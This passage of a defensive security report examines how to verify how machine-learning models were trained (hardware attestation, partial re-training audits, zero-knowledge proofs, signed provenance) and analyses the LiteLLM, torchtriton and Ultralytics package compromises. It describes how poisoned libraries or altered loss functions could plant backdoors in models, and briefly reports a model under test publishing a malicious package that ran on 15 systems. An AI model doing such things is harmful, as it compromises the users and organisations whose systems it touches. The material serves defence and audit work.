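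Hashing a 100-terabyte dataset would take about 23 hours at 1.2 GB per second, the rate that Meiklejohn and colleagues' measurements imply for large models. That is tolerable for a training run of several weeks. The record also needs the random seed, because the dataset's hash doesn't determine the order in which training uses the examples.

Rounding causes a harder problem, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. If a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the chip model and the software version. The tiny differences carry over into later steps and can change the finished weights.

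Software engineers can check some provenance records by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes, but this is harder to do for a trained model. *ExclaveFL* (2024) points out that even when a publisher releases all the code and data, checking that this code and data produced the model means repeating the whole training, and the result may differ even if the record is accurate.

### Hardware that certifies which software ran

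A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the machine's administrator. Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software inside it and signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. An outsider compares the hashes with those of approved software and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The insurer could then rent a training service without trusting the people who run it.

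*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Intel. A small program running alongside the training job hashes all the job's inputs and outputs and adds a signed report from the hardware. It stores the result in a modified version of Rekor, the log that Sigstore uses. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a model back through every stage.

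Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results, using starting models with about two billion weights. The protection increased training time by less than 8%. They call these tests preliminary, and they argue for their security claims without testing them by attacking the system. They also cite other researchers who measured a slowdown of under 10% when fine-tuning models such as Llama 2.

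Graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, were the weak point at the time. Atlas protected data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor, but Spoczynski and colleagues said hardware support for certifying the graphics processor itself was still a challenge.

Atlas also isn't designed to protect against physical attacks, which have turned out to be practical. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that uses a home-made device, costing less than $1,000, connected to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign the hardware's reports. With such a signing key, an attacker can falsely certify that software ran in a protected environment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the owner of a data centre has.

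A more basic limitation for supply-chain attacks is that SLSA's draft assumes full trust in the software that comes with the approved image or that the job installs later. If the image contains a poisoned version of PyTorch, the hardware will correctly certify that this version ran. Certification therefore protects the insurer from a dishonest cloud provider, but not from a bad library that the insurer approved.

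### Repeating parts of the run

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on special hardware can repeat some of the training. The trainer saves a checkpoint every few steps. The auditor picks some of these checkpoints, runs the declared code on the declared data from each one, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If a dishonest trainer altered a share f of the segments and the auditor repeats m randomly chosen segments, the chance of finding at least one altered segment is about 1 − (1 − f)^m. For example, the letter-sorter's 3,000 steps could be split into 300 segments of ten. If the trainer added a second loss in a tenth of the segments, repeating 22 would expose it about 90% of the time and take 7% of the original computation. If the trainer altered only one segment, perhaps by swapping the weights, the same audit would find it only 7% of the time. The auditor can improve the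 odds by choosing the segments in which the weights changed most.

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, an auditor repeats a segment of the training and compares the result with a saved checkpoint. The auditor has to accept small differences between the two because of rounding. In 2022, other researchers used this tolerance to construct false training histories that passed the check and took less computation than honest training.

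Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for a tolerance in a 2024 paper on verifiable training. Their method calculates with more digits than it needs and then rounds, which removes most small differences between processors. In the few cases where a number is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it was rounded and the auditor rounds it the same way. In their tests, different types of NVIDIA graphics processor produced identical weights. The largest model they tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

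If repeating the same training gives identical results, a trainer and an auditor can quickly find the step where their runs first differ. The auditor must repeat the whole run before they can compare hashes of their checkpoints from the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half of the run. Otherwise, it is in the first half. By halving the range each time, they can narrow 3,000 steps to one in about 12 comparisons, and a judge has to repeat only that step.

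In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that such audits either expose private weights and data or require as much computing power as the original training. The insurer would have to give its customers' letters to the auditor, which may be unacceptable or illegal.

Repeating a training run also fails to detect a bad component that both sides use. Muto and Suzaki (2026) note in *Attestable Build Chain* that repeating a software build shows whether the outputs match but not what happened during the build. If the trainer and the auditor install the same poisoned library, they will get the same backdoored weights. To detect the backdoor, the auditor would have to use a clean copy of the library from another source, or different software that does the same calculation.

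### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The trainer first publishes commitments to the training data and the weights, which keep both hidden but prevent the trainer from changing them later. The proof system turns the training calculation into a large set of equations, and the trainer produces a short proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them. If the cryptography and the program are sound, a false result has a negligible chance of passing the check.

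The calculation is public, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) mentions as a drawback for companies that treat their training methods as trade secrets. This helps the insurer, because an expert could check the equations for a second loss function. The proof also covers the arithmetic rather than the program that carried it out, so a poisoned library that calculated something else could not produce a valid proof.

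The difficulty is cost. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, judges training substantially harder to prove than the use of a finished model, because training takes many steps, each depending on the last, and often involves randomness. Liang and colleagues collected figures for earlier systems:

| System | Type of model | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression, a simple classifier | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment |
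| ZKAudit | Small image network | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Kaizen | Image network | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, a proof for 3,000 steps would take about a month, for a network far smaller than most language models.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed by proving only a limited kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. With 2,048 tokens, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove using the smaller of two matrix sizes and 31.2 seconds using the larger. The letter-sorter's 3,000 steps would take between 14 and 26 hours to prove. A laptop could check the final proof, which is about 4 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second. If other researchers can reproduce these figures, this method could be practical for a firm to use on an important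 model.

The newest system, zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, handles much larger models by proving something weaker. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Since the trainer didn't know the texts in advance, the model can't have been adjusted to suit them.

Liang and colleagues estimate that producing this proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. The commitment takes longer, about half an hour for the largest model, but the trainer makes it only once. They calculated these times by measuring each type of operation separately on artificial numbers and adding the results, and did not time a complete proof.

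Despite its name, zkLLMPoT doesn't prove how a model was trained. A model with a backdoor would pass if the auditor's texts didn't contain the trigger, just as it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee of safety or provenance. The proof would be useful against a company that advertises one model and supplies a worse one.

### Bills of materials and the IETF draft

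A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for software, and both now have versions for AI that can include datasets and models. If somebody finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its bills of materials for models that depend on it. A provenance record contains some of the same information, but it also includes who ran the training and with which settings. Tan and colleagues use in-toto provenance records to document how a model was made and a CycloneDX bill of materials to list what a user needs to know before running it.

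A CycloneDX or SPDX list may be unsigned, but its owner can put it inside a signed in-toto statement. The documentation of Xygeni, a security company, includes both formats among the types of in-toto statement, and Tan and colleagues combine a CycloneDX list with Sigstore signatures. Sharif's claim in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) that the two formats "provide no cryptographic verification" is therefore misleading. Signed lists can still be false, as can the signed records that Sharif proposes, one of which states that all the training data is licensed.

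Sharif's individual Internet-Draft proposes a chain of signed records covering, in order, the training data, the weights, any compressed copy, the deployed model and each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. The draft is not a standard, and its listed expiry date was 2 October 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

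The draft would do little against attacks on training code and configuration. Its record for the weights has fields for the model's architecture, the number of layers and the hash of the training-data record, but none for the training script or its settings. Altering the loss function or learning rate would therefore leave the chain intact. The record for a compressed copy, however, does include the hash of the program that compressed it.

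### Official and industry guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track where their data comes from and to use digital signatures to authenticate changes to it. The guidance focuses more on data than on training code.

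CoSAI's guidance, which its governing board approved in September 2025, covers more of the process. It distinguishes claims that a file is unchanged, claims about how it was made, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. It describes three levels of maturity. At the first level, a firm signs each model as a single object. At the second, it links the signature to those of the models and other components it used. At the third, it keeps detailed records and lets software enforce a policy, as the letter server does with its six rules.

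The tools lagged behind this advice. In June 2025, OpenSSF said it had still to work with CoSAI on adding training data sources and hardware details to its model-signing format. In September, CoSAI said later releases of the signing tool would support signed provenance. At that point, a firm that wanted level 3 had to produce the provenance record with other software and link it to the signed model through the root hash.

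CoSAI also expects firms at different levels to exchange models, and recommends checking whatever evidence exists when part of the chain is missing. For the letter-sorter, the firm's own record can cover everything from the download on. If example-lab publishes only a signature, the record can identify the starting model exactly but can't show how example-lab trained it.

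## Would these checks have stopped the real package compromises?

In 2026, attackers twice put malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. In March they used stolen publishing credentials, and in October they took over the company's release pipeline, the automated jobs that build, sign and publish its software. The company had strengthened that pipeline after the first attack, so the second shows how well signing and build records protect users when an attacker controls the system that produces them.

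LiteLLM passes a program's requests to language models from many companies. It isn't a training library, but other tools install it as a dependency, including some for building AI agents. The insurer's developer might therefore have it on her training machine without having chosen it. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 92 million times a month.

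### March: stolen publishing credentials

The March attack started with Trivy, a program LiteLLM's pipeline used to scan software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and moved 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub add-on to malicious commits, according to Datadog Security Labs (2026). A project that specified an old version of the add-on by its tag could therefore get the attackers' code.

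Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company's pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it and ran every job in one shared environment. That environment also held long-lived passwords for PyPI and container image hosts. The company believes that the malicious Trivy scanner read those passwords and that the attackers then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline.

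Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. In the first version, the malicious code was in the proxy server file. The second also contained `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts and can run code in them, so this version attacked even machines where LiteLLM was installed but never used.

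The code collected cloud passwords, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, then sent them to a server with an address resembling LiteLLM's. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the code also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a program that could fetch more files later.

A bug in the attackers' code helped to expose them. The code started a new Python process, which read the `.pth` file and started another, and so on. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the researcher Callum McMahon's computer ran out of memory and that he traced the problem to the new package. Without the bug, the packages might have stayed up for much longer.

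The attack did a lot of damage in just 40 minutes. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 company domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

A careful user could have noticed something was wrong. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that neither compromised version had a matching release on GitHub. The source repository was clean, so comparing it with the package would have revealed the extra file. After the attack, LiteLLM made this comparison for releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and published their hashes.

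Pinning would have been less work, and anyone who had pinned an earlier version was safe. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were also safe, because its build used a list of exact versions. A signature check would not have helped, because LiteLLM began signing its container images only after the attack, so users had no reason to find a missing signature suspicious.

### October: a release from the real pipeline

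LiteLLM's first explanation of the October attack was partly wrong. On 21 October it suspected that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal server. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, replaced that explanation two days later, tracing the attack to a master key in a public repository. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the sequence from the company's corrected account:

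1. On 27 May, somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to a server running LiteLLM's experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used it to get into the platform and take a GitHub token. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to all its repositories.
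3. The attacker added commits that made automated jobs leak their secrets, and so obtained the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step would have been harder a week earlier, when publishing still required an account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The team had since relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because customers needed fixes more often. Two-person approval guards against one careless or dishonest engineer, but here one attacker could act as both engineers.

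According to LiteLLM, the pipeline then "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious container image was available from 11:46 to 14:20 under four tags, including `latest`.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the new version contained a `.pth` file that stole passwords and a `sitecustomize.py` file that let the attacker run further code. Python loads both kinds of file at startup, and pip runs on Python, so an administrator who used pip to look for the package would start the malware again. LiteLLM advised deleting the files from the command line first.

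The attacker wanted access to language models. LiteLLM's proxy server can store a firm's keys for many model providers in one database, and the malware tried to copy those keys. The Vanguard USA reports that within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach.

Download counts give a rough idea of how much pinning helped. LiteLLM has about 23 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket, which works out to around 235,000 in 104 minutes. Another security company, Wiz, put downloads of the new version at about 49,000, so only about a fifth of the downloads in that time seem to have been the new version. Many of the rest probably came from automated jobs that asked for an older version, though traffic varies by the hour and PyPI mirrors distort such counts.

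### A source with an extra hyphen

LiteLLM's real GitHub repository is `BerriAI/litellm`. According to Help Net Security, the build records for the malicious container image listed the source as `Berri-AI/litellm`. IT-Administrator reports that the attacker used the owner's token to turn off protection on a branch, then replaced its workflow with one that fetched code from the lookalike repository. Both reports draw on the company's first account, parts of which it later corrected, but the build records are separate evidence that the source was the lookalike repository.

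If the report is right, the provenance record accurately identified the repository that the pipeline had used, and an automatic rule requiring exactly `BerriAI/litellm` would have rejected the image. A person reading the record might easily have missed the hyphen. A rule requiring only that a record exist, or that it have a valid signature, would have accepted the image.

Reading the source code would not have helped either. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that an audit of the repository alone could miss the malicious files, because the official 1.107.0 tag on GitHub did not contain them. Users had to examine the package or image they had installed.

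The table shows how each check would have performed against the two attacks. The entries for trial installations are judgements, because nobody has published such a test.

| Check | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pin to an earlier version and its hash | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Signature on the container image | The official image was not affected | Accepts the malicious image |
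| Build record with the exact source name | No such record to check | Rejects the malicious image |
| Review of the official source code | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Comparison of the package with that source | Finds extra code | Finds extra files |
| Trial installation on an isolated machine | Probably runs out of memory | Probably shows a strange process at startup |
| One-day wait before installing a new version | Avoids it | Avoids it |

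The one-day wait looks surprisingly effective for such a simple rule, and Dholakia and Jaff planned something similar for LiteLLM's own dependencies. But waiting depends on other people finding the problem first, and McMahon found the March malware because he had installed it. If ordinary users waited, researchers would still scan new packages, but some attacks would take longer to find. Waiting also delays security fixes. It wouldn't have protected projects from the Trivy add-on's moved tags, because the version numbers were old and only the code behind them was new.

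### Why the March repairs didn't hold

After March, LiteLLM switched to trusted publishing, a PyPI feature that lets a project specify which workflow in which repository may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and PyPI gives it a credential that soon expires. This change addressed the weakness behind the first attack, because there is no permanent PyPI password for a malicious scanner to steal.

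The company made several other changes too. In October the attacker had an answer to each of them.

| Protection added after March | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Ran the workflow that receives them |
| Signatures on container images | Got the pipeline to sign the malicious image |
| Protected branches | Turned off the protection with the owner's token |
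| Container tags that can't move to another image | Published a new version, which `latest` then pointed to |
| Approval from one office laptop | Used two engineers' tokens after the team relaxed the rule |

Most of these protections relied on GitHub accounts, so the owner's token undermined several of them at once. A stolen token alone wouldn't have satisfied the laptop rule, so that rule might have stopped the release if the team had kept it. But an attacker with an owner's powers might have found a way to change that rule as well.

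LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. Users then had to decide whether the new key was genuine, knowing that somebody had controlled an owner's account. GitHub didn't at first mark the commit containing the new key as verified. By 30 October it did, and LiteLLM had also published the key's fingerprint in its incident report. LiteLLM told users they could fetch the key by commit or by release tag, and recommended the commit. An attacker with owner access could perhaps have redirected the tag, but not the commit.

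In November, LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October release, because the attacker ran the company's real workflow and the certificate would have contained that workflow's identity. To reject such a release, a user would have to check more than the signer's identity, for instance whether the workflow came from a reviewed commit.

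The company also said it was revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers' platforms. Revoking tokens seems to address the cause of the October attack more directly than a better signature would, since revoking one key in May would have closed the route the attacker took.

### Packages that people train with

Two older attacks involved software for training models. In both, the attackers had a good position from which to alter training.

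The first was torchtriton, which the test versions of PyTorch used to generate fast code for graphics processors. PyTorch kept the genuine package on its own download site. In December 2022, somebody registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that package instead of the real one. For about five days, people who installed the latest test version of PyTorch on Linux got the malicious package. Its hidden program ran when other code imported the package. According to PyTorch's notice, the program read environment variables, SSH keys and up to a thousand files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as DNS lookups. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

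A list of exact hashes would have stopped torchtriton, because the impostor's hash would not have been on it. But people who install a new test version every day are unlikely to keep such a list, so a rule about where each package may come from would suit them better. PyTorch renamed the dependency and reserved the old name on PyPI.

The second attack, in December 2024, hit Ultralytics, a library for training models that detect objects in images. The attacker proposed a change to the project from a branch whose name contained commands. One of the project's workflows inserted the branch name into a command line, which ran the attacker's commands. This let the attacker plant files in a cache that the publishing workflow later used. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 then reached PyPI with code that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

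Ultralytics already used trusted publishing, and PyPI had just introduced attestations that record which repository and workflow published a file. The two malicious versions had valid attestations with the correct repository, because the project's own workflow had published them. A check that the source name matches exactly, which should have caught LiteLLM's October image, would have accepted both. However, a user noticed that the published package differed from the code on GitHub.

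Within days, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked. Neither version had an attestation, so a user who required attestations would have rejected both. Ultralytics suffered attacks through a compromised pipeline and a stolen credential within one week, and both kinds of attack later hit LiteLLM.

The malicious version of mistralai, from May 2026, belongs with the LiteLLM case rather than with these two, because the package connects programs to the French company Mistral's models and doesn't train anything. Version 2.4.6 was part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The campaign was called "Mini Shai-Hulud" after an earlier npm worm that stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more packages. According to LiteLLM, the malware ran whenever a program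 imported mistralai. LiteLLM's users were not affected because LiteLLM contacts Mistral directly and never installs the package.

AI models can also carry out package attacks. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had published a malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

### When the evidence is valid and the code is bad

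The Ultralytics attack and the October attack on LiteLLM both compromised the builder. The build system that users were supposed to trust built the malicious packages and produced genuine provenance records for them. SLSA's higher levels would make such records harder to forge, but neither attacker needed to forge one. Blocking the route used against Ultralytics would have required isolating the publishing job from anything an outsider could write to, including the cache.

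Comparing the package with its source would have exposed both releases, though the comparison is not always easy. LiteLLM 1.107.0 came in seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows. Compiled files don't resemble their source, so a full comparison means building the package again. In this case, comparing file names would have been enough, because two startup files had no counterpart in the repository. If the attacker had hidden the code inside an existing compiled file, the user would have had to rebuild the package and compare the results.

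LiteLLM's October attacker had owner-level access and could presumably have put the malicious code into the official repository instead of a lookalike. The package would then have matched its source, and the build record would have contained the right repository name. Ordinary users would have had to rely on somebody reading the code. Using a lookalike repository made the change less visible to LiteLLM's own engineers but left a clue in the build record.

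Pinning has a similar limit. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy's add-on to a commit before 19 March, the moved tags would not have affected it. If it had first pinned the add-on on 20 March by copying the commit behind a tag, it might have pinned the malicious code and kept running it after the Trivy project repaired the tags.

Most users don't encounter these problems because they don't check attestations. PyPI verifies an attestation when it receives one and shows it on the package's page. But according to PyPI, only roughly a sixth of uploads in 2025 had one, so a missing attestation meant little, and pip did not check attestations during installation. An installer could instead warn users when a new version lacks an attestation and the previous ten versions had them. This would have caught the later compromised Ultralytics releases without requiring any knowledge from the user, but it would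 have accepted the earlier ones.

Containers can leave users with even less evidence. A deployment file that specifies `latest` doesn't show which image started on the morning of 21 October. Menow recommends matching each start time with the image's exact identifier, which is possible only if the firm kept both.

### Has an attacker altered somebody's training?

These attacks all took over machines, but none is known to have changed what a model learned. The LiteLLM malware and torchtriton stole credentials and files, and the Ultralytics malware mined cryptocurrency.

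This is partly a matter of money. An attacker can sell or use a stolen cloud password within hours. To profit from a backdoored letter-sorter, the attacker must find out where it runs, send it a letter containing the trigger and make money from the wrong answer. Criminals who publish a public package usually don't know who will use it or what models they will train.

But criminals do alter library functions when it pays. In August 2025, GitLab (2025) found lookalike packages for Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. The attackers had changed the function for staking, in which users lock up some of their coins to earn rewards, so that it sent the user's whole balance to them without asking for confirmation. Because the theft happened during an operation that the user had started and that normally contacts the network, it was less conspicuous than a separate program that collects passwords.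 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss function works in much the same way, but it leaves no sign as obvious as an empty wallet.

The known cases are also better evidence about noisy attacks than about quiet ones. McMahon's computer ran out of memory, cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of processing power, and stolen passwords leave traces when somebody uses them. A second loss function might only slow training. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried it, but better evidence that such attacks are not common, because researchers examine the code of suspicious packages and would probably have found some by now.

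The October malware could have tampered with training. If LiteLLM was installed in the same Python environment as PyTorch, `sitecustomize.py` ran before the training script. It could have replaced PyTorch's loss calculation in memory without changing any PyTorch files, so their hashes would still have matched. The malware could also fetch new code from the attacker, so the package's contents don't show everything that ran on a particular machine.

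A firm that had LiteLLM 1.107.0 on a training machine should therefore also retrain any model it trained there while the malware was present, or at least not use the model until someone has examined it. If a separate training service recorded the installed libraries, the firm can find those models by searching the service's records for that version.
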